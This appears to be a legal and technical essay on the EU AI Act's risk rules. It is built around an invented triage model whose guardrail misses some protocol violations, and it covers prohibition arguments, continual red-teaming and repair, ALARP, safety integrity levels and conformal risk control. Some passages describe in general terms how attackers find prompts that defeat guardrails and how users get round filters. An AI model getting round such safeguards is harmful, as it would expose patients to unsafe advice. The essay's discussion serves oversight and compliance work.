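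A triage draft is a finished piece of text, so the halting problem doesn't arise and a doctor can check any one draft in a few minutes. The theorem would matter more if the system wrote and ran its own code. Pérez-Acle's advice on wording rules applies in both cases. Evidence can confirm that a program visibly did something, such as recording an approval before acting, but not that it will never do something. The company could check mechanically that each draft for new chest pain orders an electrocardiogram within ten minutes, but not that no draft will ever endanger a patient.

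The premise behind both prohibition and repair therefore needs rewording. A filter can easily avoid misses by blocking everything, but for a policy as complex as a hospital protocol, nobody has built one that misses nothing and still passes enough good drafts to be useful. In the triage example, just halving the miss rate more than doubled the false blocks, and eliminating misses might mean blocking most of what the model writes.

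### Prohibition: an argument from engineering

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that a "safety-critical AI system" is a contradiction in terms. Engineers designing a bridge or a nuclear reactor first list the ways it could fail, then estimate how likely and how serious each failure is. Developers use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can't write down in full. Yao reasons that they therefore can't list every way of breaking those rules, so they can't complete the first step of a safety assessment. According to Yao, this would be "grounds for immediate project termination" in any other branch of engineering.

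The argument applies strongly to the triage company, which uses a language model because nobody could write a rule for every combination of symptoms. Its miss rate of 10% comes from 200 violations that doctors found in a sample of drafts. That rate is weak evidence about kinds of error that have not yet occurred, perhaps because they require a rare disease and an unusual drug together. Yao adds that learning to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster takes more than a million real examples, and no hospital would want to collect those.

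Yao also argues that the required failure rate falls as systems become more capable, because they could do more harm. For high-impact systems, Yao sets the rate at one in a billion. At that rate, a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about once every 11.6 days.

The paper supports all this with a series of theorems, but they are weaker than its conclusions. One concerns the difficulty of checking that a system is safe. Yao shows that this is "coNP-complete", roughly as hard as confirming that a logical formula is true for every possible input, when the tolerated error rate is below

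2⁻ᵐ

where *m* is the number of binary inputs. For a tolerance of one in a billion, that condition holds only up to 29 inputs. Such a system has about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer could often just try them all. For larger systems the theorem no longer covers a tolerance of one in a billion, although Yao claims that it applies to any sufficiently complex system.

According to another theorem, robustly safe systems have "measure zero", which means that a random choice would practically never produce one. To support it, Yao sampled 50,000 simple random policies and found that 0.372%, or about 186, met a safety threshold of 1%. Those policies are rare, but if they had measure zero, the sample should have contained none.

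The point about listing hazards doesn't depend on these theorems, so their problems don't affect it. The best reply to it is Yao's own comparison with aviation. Commercial flying, which Yao calls humanity's best safety-critical system, has reached about "six nines" of safety, or one failure in a million, after a century of learning from crashes. The one-in-a-billion standard is a thousand times stricter and would ground every airline. Engineers also list only the credible failures, as Yao's own account says, and add others when accidents reveal them.

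Yao's paper ends with three options: limit what AI systems can do until people can verify them, accept a risk that nobody can rule out, or invent new ways to make systems safe. It does not call for a ban, which would follow only if accepting the risk is wrong in itself.

### Prohibition: an argument from absolute rights

One reason to think so is that some rights are absolute, meaning that no purpose can justify infringing them. The right not to be tortured is the standard example, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights describes human dignity as inviolable. If a system will sometimes infringe such a right, no failure rate is low enough to be acceptable, and the provider can't defend the system by pointing to its benefits for everyone else.

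Measuring the failure rate strengthens this argument. Suppose hospitals use the triage system for 500,000 drafts a year. At a violation rate of 0.2%, the company can expect about 1,000 bad drafts to reach nurses. It doesn't know which patients they will concern, but it knows roughly how many there will be. Selling the product with that knowledge looks more like a decision than the kind of mistake a tired nurse makes when misreading a chart.

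The full argument for prohibition is hard to attribute to anyone, and the nearest published views are more cautious. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, cite Gellert, Yeung and Bygrave, and Malgieri and Santos in connection with the view that measuring the value of a fundamental right is contradictory. But a right that cannot be measured is not necessarily absolute. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, ask how a software firm could judge what level of residual risk to fundamental rights is "acceptable". They object that the Act leaves too much of this judgement to firms, which is a reason for closer public control rather than for banning every fallible system.

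Lawmakers could have written the absolute view into the Act. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), a risk-based law can accept or refuse compromises of fundamental rights, and the EU chose to accept some by adopting the idea of "acceptable" risk. The draft European standard on AI risk management takes the same approach, since BSI, the British standards body, describes it as using a single process for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

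Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act weighs rights against other aims throughout. For example, it bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace but allows them for medical or safety reasons. The interference with the worker's rights may be just as great in both cases, but the different purpose changes the result. They also point out that a company's freedom to conduct business is itself a right under the Charter. The Act bans some practices outright, but it defines them largely by their purpose and effects, and it does not ban a system simply because its filter sometimes fails.

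Many of the rights at stake in triage are not absolute. The Charter allows proportionate limits on data protection, for instance. Rights can also conflict. A guardrail that blocked every draft would protect patients from bad advice but withhold good advice from those who needed it.

A more general objection is that if a predictable number of serious errors were enough to justify a ban, the ban would also have to cover human decision-makers and most machines. Nurses and doctors misjudge urgency at some rate, and hospitals continue to employ them despite knowing this and being able to estimate next year's errors about as well as the company can. Ventilators, lifts and cars also fail at known rates.

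Defenders of prohibition could reply that AI systems differ from nurses in two ways. A nurse can explain a decision and answer for it. Nurses also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a flaw in one model can cause the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. These are good reasons to require stricter controls and a lower failure rate for an AI system than for a single nurse, but they don't explain why the rate must be zero.

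The case for a ban also depends on how often errors occur without the system. Suppose nurses working alone make a serious triage error with 10 patients in 1,000, and nurses using the system do so with 7. Banning the system would lead to serious errors with three more patients in every thousand. If the figures were reversed, a ban would be justified because the system made care worse, not merely because it sometimes failed.

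A strict duty to keep reducing risk has similar problems. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, found this requirement unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. A provider can nearly always reduce risk a little further by blocking more, until the product does nothing.

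### The case for continual repair

Because filters are imperfect, NIST recommends that developers keep working on security after launch. The recommendations, which are Vassilev's, have three parts. Red teams should search constantly for prompts that defeat the guardrails, so that the developer finds them before attackers do. Developers should update the guardrails whenever a new weakness is found. Organisations should also plan to limit the damage from attacks that still succeed and to recover quickly. The measured record of real filters justifies these steps even without the theorem.

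The aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Attackers will probably give up when an attack takes more resources than it is worth to them, even if a weakness remains. In Vassilev's account, updates help because a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones, so attackers have to start again.

Sharing attacks weakens this effect. If a working attack costs $100,000 to find, the cost per use is $100,000 when one person uses it once, but $100 when a thousand people do. NIST quotes Vassilev warning that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same weakness elsewhere soon after. The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the difficulty of finding the attack, because a quick fix limits how many people can use the attack.

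Repair need not bring the number of weaknesses to zero either. Suppose a team finds and fixes half of the open weaknesses every three months, while changes to the model and the product add four new ones. The number settles where the fixes balance the additions:

open weaknesses = new weaknesses per quarter ÷ share fixed per quarter = 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8

The team could halve this number by doubling its success rate or by making changes that introduce half as many weaknesses. Each fix may also cause more false blocks, so a company that only ever tightened its filter could make its product very secure but lose all its users.

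The economic argument fits some high-risk systems better than others. A job applicant may gain from misleading a system that ranks candidates, and will spend only a limited time trying. Nurses using the triage model have no such motive. Its bad drafts mostly come from ordinary use, such as an unusual combination of symptoms, and making attacks harder would not make those rarer. For this product, "red-teaming" should mean doctors searching for cases the system handles badly, along with regular checks on a random sample of real drafts. Limiting the damage would mean telling nurses when the system is unreliable, having a senior doctor review the riskiest cases, and being able to switch the system off without delaying care.

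### What repair could show an assessor

Suppose the triage company has followed this advice for a year and must now show that its product complies with the AI Act. Since the triage system is probably a medical device, an independent assessor would normally examine it. For the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, by contrast, Smuha and Yeung explain that the Act largely leaves providers to assess their own compliance, and public authorities usually step in only afterwards.

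As evidence, the company could report how many hours its testers had worked, what they had found, how serious each problem was and how long each repair took. It could retest the current version on every past failure to check that none had come back. It could also hold a drill in which staff find a dangerous fault, warn the hospitals and return to an earlier version, and report how many hours that took.

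Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. If testers found nothing last month, the filter may be very good or the testers may have been poor. A long list of repaired faults could come from a careful company or a badly built product. The assessor would need to know who the testers were, what access they had and whether their effort stayed the same from month to month. Even then, the record would mostly cover faults the company had already fixed, rather than the remaining ones that patients face.

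Updates create another difficulty, because the product an assessor examines in March may have a different filter by April. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes an extreme version of this problem, in which systems rewrite their own code. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. The result is much less worrying for a triage company, which needs an answer for only one product and can test each new version before release. It does suggest that a certificate should name the version it covers. The company could agree in advance which tests every update must pass, and keep a fixed set of cases that its developers never see, so they can't tune the filter to the test.

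The AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring their systems after sale, so some form of continual repair is already a legal duty. But the Act also requires a system to comply before it goes on the market, and a promise to fix future problems does not show that the current version complies. If repairs have cut the miss rate from 10% to 5%, the assessor still has to decide whether 5% is low enough for patients now.

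## The case that the law asks for acceptable risk, not zero risk

The AI Act sets no maximum miss rate. Articles 9 (risk management) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) allow a provider to sell a high-risk system that it knows will sometimes fail, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. But the provider must also have taken certain steps to make the system safer, even if its failure rate is low.

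The 2026 amendments left both articles unchanged, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Courts haven't had to interpret them, since the requirements don't apply until December 2027. The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. Providers therefore have little to go on except the articles' wording and the history behind it.

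### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to run a risk management system, a documented process that continues throughout the AI system's life. The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are, takes measures against them and tests the result. If monitoring after sale reveals new risks, the provider repeats the process.

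The Act requires the provider to look only for risks that are known or "reasonably foreseeable". This partly answers Yao's objection that nobody can list every way a machine-learning system might fail. The triage company must cover the hazards that a competent provider would think of, and add others as they appear. It could hardly call a missed heart attack unforeseeable, since any emergency doctor would name it, but a dangerous reaction between a rare disease and an unusual drug might be unforeseeable.

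The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a nurse might enter a child's symptoms into a product meant for adults. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also counts a busy doctor's over-reliance on a diagnostic system as foreseeable misuse. According to Teichmann, the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) don't oblige providers to retrain a system for every misuse, and input checks or warnings may be enough.

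Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through development, design or adequate technical information. Read literally, this oddly excludes a grave risk that nobody could reduce, so that risk would not have to be acceptable. The exclusion is probably narrow in practice, because a provider can reduce most risks at least slightly by warning people about them. It seems mainly to cover problems the provider can't influence, such as a hospital having too few nurses. The triage company can't use it to disregard missed violations, because a better model or filter or a clearer warning could reduce those.

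Paragraph 5 requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design and development, "in as far as technically feasible". Where some risk remains, the provider must add adequate controls if appropriate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. So if a provider knows that its model confuses two drugs and could correct this, it can't just mention the problem in the manual.

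It is unclear whether a guardrail counts as part of a system's design or as a control. The legal scholar Schuett, discussing a language model that produces abusive text, treated further training of the model as design and safety filters as a control. On that view, the triage guardrail has to be "adequate", a fairly loose standard. But the company builds the guardrail into its product, and the European Commission's draft guidelines suggest that the model and the filter count as one system. The guardrail would then be part of the system's design, and the company would have to improve it as far as technically feasible, so a cautious provider would plan for that stricter standard.

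After all these measures, the provider must judge the residual risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. Suppose that 10 of the 200 violations in the triage sample sent patients with chest pain to the waiting room, and that the guardrail missed 8 of those 10 but only 12 of the other 190. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the rate for chest pain is 80%, and good results on the other violations can't make up for that.

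A system can also pass on every hazard and fail overall. If it had 50 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death in a given year, the chance of at least one death would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or nearly 5% a year. The provider might reasonably accept each hazard alone and still find the total too high.

### What Article 15 adds

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The appropriate level presumably depends on the use, so a triage system would need to be more accurate than one that sorts job applications into departments. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it contains no figures.

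Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. This duty would make little sense if lawmakers had expected perfect accuracy. Providers have some freedom in choosing the metrics, and a poor choice could mislead a hospital. The triage guardrail sorts 9,686 of the 10,000 sample drafts correctly, an accuracy of 96.9%. A filter that passed every draft would score 98%, because 98% of drafts follow the protocol. The company would tell the hospital far more by declaring the miss rate and the false-block rate separately.

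The wording on faults is stricter. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. If the triage company let all drafts through while the guardrail was down, even though nurses could easily manage without the drafts, it would struggle to argue that the system was as resilient as possible.

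Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the triage company regularly retrained its guardrail on live drafts and labeled a draft correct whenever a nurse accepted it. Each violation that both the guardrail and the nurse missed would become an example of good advice, and the guardrail could get steadily worse at catching violations of that kind.

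High-risk systems must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The provision as a whole suggests that they need not stop every attack, although this requirement could be read more strictly on its own. Technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and where appropriate they must include ways to detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them. A provider would not need to respond to attacks if it could prevent them all. For the triage company, the main concern would be someone tampering with the patient records that the system reads. A nurse who gets round the guardrail is an authorised user, so that problem fits better under foreseeable misuse in Article 9.

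Under the 2026 amendments, some systems that meet the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Their providers will still have to show that accuracy and robustness are at an appropriate level.

### How lawmakers changed the wording

The Commission's April 2021 proposal was stricter, since it required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace this phrase to EU medical device law, which defines it as reducing risk as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio". Official guidance on device safety gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current to cut tissue. Less power would make it safer, but below a certain level it would stop working, so the manufacturer doesn't have to reduce the power that far.

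The 2021 proposal left out this definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino infer that the Commission wanted a narrow reading, under which providers could not consider what they lost by reducing risk. The Commission had taken a similar position in 2010, when it objected to an international standard for medical devices because the standard treated "as far as possible" like "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that takes cost into account. Under the later European version, manufacturers had to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

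The results were poor. An industry group for notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify devices, reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected that firms would also hide their weighing of costs against benefits under the AI Act.

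The 2021 proposal required providers to take account of the "state of the art", which might have shown them when they had reduced risk enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found this phrase close to circular, since it was unclear whether technical standards had to follow the state of the art or would define it. They also feared it would come to mean whatever the largest companies did. Their example was Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI.

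Schuett read the same proposal as leaving room for judgement. On this reading, a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it, although a provider can't rely only on its own appetite for risk. Schuett added that a risk can count as acceptable only after the provider has taken all the required measures to the required standard. If the risk is still too high then, the provider must stop developing and deploying the system.

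The two lawmaking bodies, the Council and the Parliament, both tried to soften the proposal. The Council added the limit to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, which survives as paragraph 3. It also wanted to restrict the article to risks "most likely to occur". That would have excluded rare disasters, and it does not appear in the final text. The Parliament went further than the Council on how much risk reduction was enough, but it got only some of what it wanted:

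| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to look for | "Foreseeable" | "Reasonably foreseeable" | "Reasonably foreseeable" |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
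| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | No | Yes | No |
| Involving experts and outside stakeholders | No | When relevant | No |

The final Article 9 therefore no longer requires reducing risk "as far as possible". Lawmakers kept that phrase in Article 15, for systems that continue to learn, which suggests they changed Article 9 deliberately.

It is harder to say how much they relaxed it. In ordinary English, "technically feasible" means nearly the same as "possible" and doesn't mention money. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the phrase mainly because the Commission had no record of interpreting it literally. They warned that it would need "reading down", or interpreting less strictly than its words suggest, using the Parliament's references to reasonableness elsewhere in the article. Lawmakers then removed two of the clearest of these references, the word "reasonably" before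 "judged" and the weighing of measures against benefits.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Teichmann fills the gap with the test that the Commission rejected for medical devices in 2010, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this test, a provider must keep reducing risk until the burden of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The test is well established in English safety law, where courts applied it to coal mines in the 1940s. It favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison does, because a provider must take a precaution even if its cost somewhat exceeds its benefit.

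Teichmann applies this idea to the whole Act. The bans cover risks that are intolerable whatever the provider does, and lightly regulated systems carry risks that are already broadly acceptable. High-risk systems fall between the two, and society tolerates them only if their providers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Teichmann bases this reading on words such as "appropriate" and "balance", and on the duty to take account of the state of the art, which is now in Article 8. On this reading, an acceptable risk can become unacceptable when better technology arrives.

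An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of test. Suppose the triage company could add another filter that would stop half of the 1,000 or so bad drafts that reach nurses each year. If 1 bad draft in 100 leads to serious harm, the filter would prevent 5 serious harms a year. If each is valued at €200,000, the benefit is €1 million. A provider must then buy the filter whenever

cost ≤ k × benefit

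where *k* is 1 for an ordinary cost–benefit test and higher for ALARP. The table uses a *k* of 3, which is also invented. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some regulators expect a larger disproportion where the risk is greater.

| Yearly cost of the filter | Cost–benefit test | ALARP, with k = 3 | Technical feasibility alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| €2 million | Optional | Required | Required |
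| €10 million | Optional | Optional | Required |

The wording of Article 9 fits the last column best. Paragraph 5 mentions technical feasibility but sets no limit based on cost. "Reasonably" appears in the rules on which risks the provider must consider, but those rules include no permission to stop reducing a risk once this becomes expensive. The "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4 concerns how the Act's requirements interact when a provider carries them out together. For example, checking a system for discrimination may require more personal data, which increases the risk to privacy. The paragraph doesn't clearly allow a provider to trade safety for money.

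The drafting history also poses a difficulty for Teichmann's argument. The Parliament proposed an explicit weighing of measures against benefits, but the final text doesn't include it. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible" in Article 15 as equivalent to ALARP, an equation the Commission refused to accept for medical devices.

Nobody could apply the strict reading literally. It would require a provider to run a hundred filters on every draft and have three doctors read the result, because doing so is technically feasible. EU law's general principle of proportionality and the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation both count against a duty to spend without limit on tiny improvements. An authority would probably stop requiring measures once they became absurdly expensive, and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a sensible description of that point.

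Teichmann's reading is therefore more convincing as a prediction of how authorities will behave than as an account of what Article 9 says. In the example, a provider that refused a €10 million filter would have a respectable argument. A provider that refused the €2 million filter would breach Article 9 under both ALARP and the literal wording. Its only defence would be an ordinary cost–benefit test, which has the weakest support in the text.

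A related dispute is whether a very useful system may carry more risk than a less useful one. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Act doesn't allow this, because it regulates risks and takes little direct account of benefits. The word "acceptable" seems broad enough to include benefits, since people normally accept a risk in order to gain something. But lawmakers left out a proposed clause on benefits, which gives Ebers's objection some support.

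This matters less for the triage company than for a firm that sells recruitment software. If the triage system is a medical device, device law already requires the company to weigh risks against benefits to patients, and Article 9 lets it combine the two risk management processes. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law protects people at least as well as the Act does. The Commission may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for those products. Unless it does so for medical devices, the company has to satisfy both laws.

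### Why a known miss rate is not in itself a breach

On any of these readings, the company doesn't break the law merely because its guardrail misses 10% of violations. Article 9 refers to "risks that cannot be eliminated" and requires the residual risk to be acceptable, which implies that some risk will remain. Since risk also depends on how serious the harm is, the miss rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

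Lawmakers accepted imperfect safeguards even in the Act's new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover systems intended for this purpose, as well as those that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces lawmakers' explanation that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Recitals aren't binding on their own, and these rules don't govern triage systems. Still, it would be strange if the Act tolerated occasional failures under these bans but demanded perfection from a filter on medical advice.

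### When an unused filter would be a breach

The company could still be in breach with the same miss rate, or even a lower one, because acceptable residual risk is only one condition. The company must also reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible, so it may not ignore an easy way to make the system safer just because the system already seems safe enough. If the system remains too dangerous after the company has done everything feasible, the company can't sell it.

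Suppose the guardrail's supplier releases a version that misses 5% of violations instead of 10%, with the same false-block rate, speed and price. The violation rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, and at 500,000 drafts a year, about 500 fewer bad drafts would reach nurses. If the triage company kept the old version because nobody had complained, it would have no good justification to give an assessor. Article 9 would require the change on any reading, even one that treats the guardrail as only a "control", because the old version would be hard to call adequate.

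Tightening the existing guardrail's threshold would cut the misses in the original sample from 20 to 10 but raise the number of good drafts blocked from 294 to 784. The hospital would lose 490 good drafts to stop 10 bad ones, or 49 for each. Article 9 requires the company to reduce risk, and misses are only one source of it. If losing a good draft does more than 1/49 (about 2%) as much harm on average as receiving a bad one, the stricter setting makes patients less safe. The company could then reject it without citing cost, but it would need evidence, such as a trial comparing nurses' performance with and without the drafts.

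For the same reason, the company needn't block everything. Blocking everything would be technically feasible and would remove every miss, but the product would no longer serve its intended purpose, and Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system performs consistently for that purpose.

Some better filters may not be feasible for this company. For instance, it can't build a probe if its licence gives it no access to the model's activations. An assessor might then ask whether the company requested access when it negotiated its written agreement with the model's supplier, and whether another supplier would have granted it. The company can more easily justify not using a filter that exists only in a research paper. In a 2022 draft request to the standards bodies, the Commission explained that the state of the art doesn't necessarily include experimental research or immature technology.

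Arguments about cost can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's published weapons filters added 23.7% to the cost of running its model in 2025 and about 1% in 2026. A triage company that rejected a filter as too expensive one year might be unable to justify that decision the next, so it should review it whenever prices or methods change.

The company should also record, with dates, which filters it considered, how they performed in tests and why it rejected them. People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was after it happens. After a patient dies, a filter that would have caught the fatal draft will look like an obvious choice, even if it performed worse than the others in tests. A dated record can't make a bad decision lawful, but it lets an assessor judge the company on what it knew at the time.

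These cases are fairly clear because they compare one filter with another. It is much harder to say whether the risk that remains with the best feasible filter is acceptable. Article 9 gives no figure for acceptable risk, although Article 9(8) requires providers to test their systems against probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand.

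## The case for numerical failure limits set in advance

Article 9(8) of the AI Act comes close to requiring a number. In the text on the European Commission's website, providers must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before they sell it. The wording makes more sense if a "probabilistic threshold" is a pass mark, such as a miss rate of at most 1%, rather than the score at which a filter blocks a draft. The thresholds must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the triage company can't choose one merely because its product would pass. But the paragraph doesn't specify the figure, which cases the company should test or how certain the result must be.

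Some engineers and auditors think that "acceptable" risk means little until the provider names a maximum failure rate, the population of cases it applies to and the confidence the test must reach. They want all three set before testing starts, because a company that has already seen the results can pick a limit it has met. Without a stated population, "a miss rate below 1%" could refer to the violations that doctors happened to collect in one hospital, or to everything nurses across Europe will enter over the next five years.

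### What a testable limit needs

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) set out this position in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. They complained that the draft required a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company that later demanded that statistical evaluation form the "binding core" of every conformity assessment (TÜV AUSTRIA, 2023). The company sells such evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in this requirement.

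Nessler and colleagues argue that developers have to measure a model's failures on random samples, much as drug companies run randomised trials, because nobody can predict those failures by analysis. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can sometimes prove that it is correct. In machine learning, an optimisation process sets millions or billions of parameters, and small changes to the setup can produce a very different model. A model may also handle several similar inputs well and fail on another that lies among them.

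They ask the provider to define the population of cases precisely enough for an outsider to draw samples from it, and to derive minimum performance requirements from its risk analysis. The provider must then test the finished model on independent random samples, and no information about those samples may have been used in training or available to the engineers. Article 9(8) covers the minimum performance requirements, at least in part, but doesn't mention random sampling.

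For the triage system, the population might be all adults who arrive at emergency departments in the countries where the company sells it, as nurses describe them, at any hour. To set the requirement, the company would reverse the usual calculation. Engineers normally take the likelihood of a failure as given and work out the risk. Here the company would decide how much harm is tolerable and work out how often the guardrail may fail. The figures used earlier, 500,000 drafts a year with 2% in violation, give 10,000 violations, and 1 in 100 of those that reach nurses leads to serious harm:

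serious harms per year = 10,000 × miss rate × 0.01

At the present miss rate of 10%, there would be 10 serious harms a year. If the company decided that it could defend at most one a year, the miss rate would have to be 1% or lower. An assessor could dispute any of these numbers more easily than a statement that the risk is acceptable.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes how TÜV Austria and its partners turned this approach into an audit catalogue. One sample requirement is that a system decide correctly in at least 99% of cases. The triage guardrail could miss up to 100 of the 200 violations and still meet that requirement, and the paper itself lists relying on accuracy alone as a typical mistake. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues also found test sets that were too small, systems trained and tested only on data from German-speaking countries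 but intended for all of Europe, and some companies that had never tested their guardrails separately from the rest of the system. The resulting certificate is private and doesn't replace the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires.

### Numbers in older safety fields

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces:

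| Level | Functions needed rarely: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Functions needed often or constantly: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

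Engineers set the failure limit for a rarely needed safety function by dividing the hazard rate they can tolerate by how often the function is needed, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every two years, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 1,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2% of the times it is needed, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

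If the triage company bought a better guardrail that missed 1.6% of violations, and each violation counted as a demand, the guardrail would fall within SIL 1, the least strict level. The company shouldn't advertise this, because the first column applies only to functions needed no more than once a year, according to the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs. A hospital that produces 10,000 drafts a year would need the guardrail about 200 times, and the guardrail would miss about three violations, or one every 2,700 hours. For SIL 1, the second column allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If every miss counted as dangerous, the guardrail's failure rate would be more than 30 times that limit.

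The standard also treats software faults differently from hardware faults. A valve wears out and fails at a random moment, but a software fault is "systematic", meaning it is part of the design and the same input triggers it every time. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* reproduces the standards body's explanation that engineers can generally prove they have met the numerical targets only for random hardware failures. They mostly assess software qualitatively, by how carefully its developers specified, built and checked it. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, confirms that the standard deliberately leaves out probabilities of systematic failure, and calls the subject controversial.

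*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that statistics have a place in software safety. A guardrail that misses a particular draft may miss it every time, but chance largely decides which patients arrive on a given day, so the misses still occur at random. This supports the approach of Nessler and colleagues. But the chapter also points out that the standard's "failure on demand" measures how often a function is unavailable. A guardrail that is running properly but misses one violation in ten is still available, so it could score zero on this measure, the best possible result.

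Aviation has a better-known target. Under European certification guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them due to failures of the aircraft's systems. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total among them:

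(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The target applies to each failure separately, so the overall accident rate can be much higher. The triage company could use the same method by setting a total limit for all serious harm and dividing it among hazards. Aviation offers less guidance on how to show that software meets such limits, because its regulators also judge software mainly by how its developers worked and don't assign it a failure probability.

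### Conformal risk control

A provider that has chosen a limit still needs a way to show that its guardrail meets it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that works with any model, however complicated. The provider collects *n* labelled calibration cases, which must not have been part of the training data, and runs the filter on them at different settings. It then chooses the least strict setting λ that satisfies

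n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration cases, α is the limit, and B is the largest possible loss on one case. For a miss rate, each case is a violation that the filter either catches (a loss of 0) or misses (a loss of 1), so B is 1 and R(λ) is the share of violations missed.

The second term is a safety margin that counts the next, unseen case as a miss. If that case resembles the calibration cases, in the sense that any of the *n* + 1 cases could equally well have come last, the expected loss on it is at most α. The proof also assumes that a stricter setting never causes more misses, which is true of a simple score threshold.

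Even a filter with no observed misses needs a minimum number of cases. With a limit of 1%, the condition becomes

1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ 99

These 99 cases must all be violations. Only 2% of triage drafts contradict the protocol, so doctors would have to review about 4,950 drafts to find that many. Each miss raises the minimum number of violations needed by 100. With the 200 violations in the triage sample, a 1% limit allows one miss and a 10% limit allows 19. The current guardrail misses 20, so it narrowly fails even the 10% limit.

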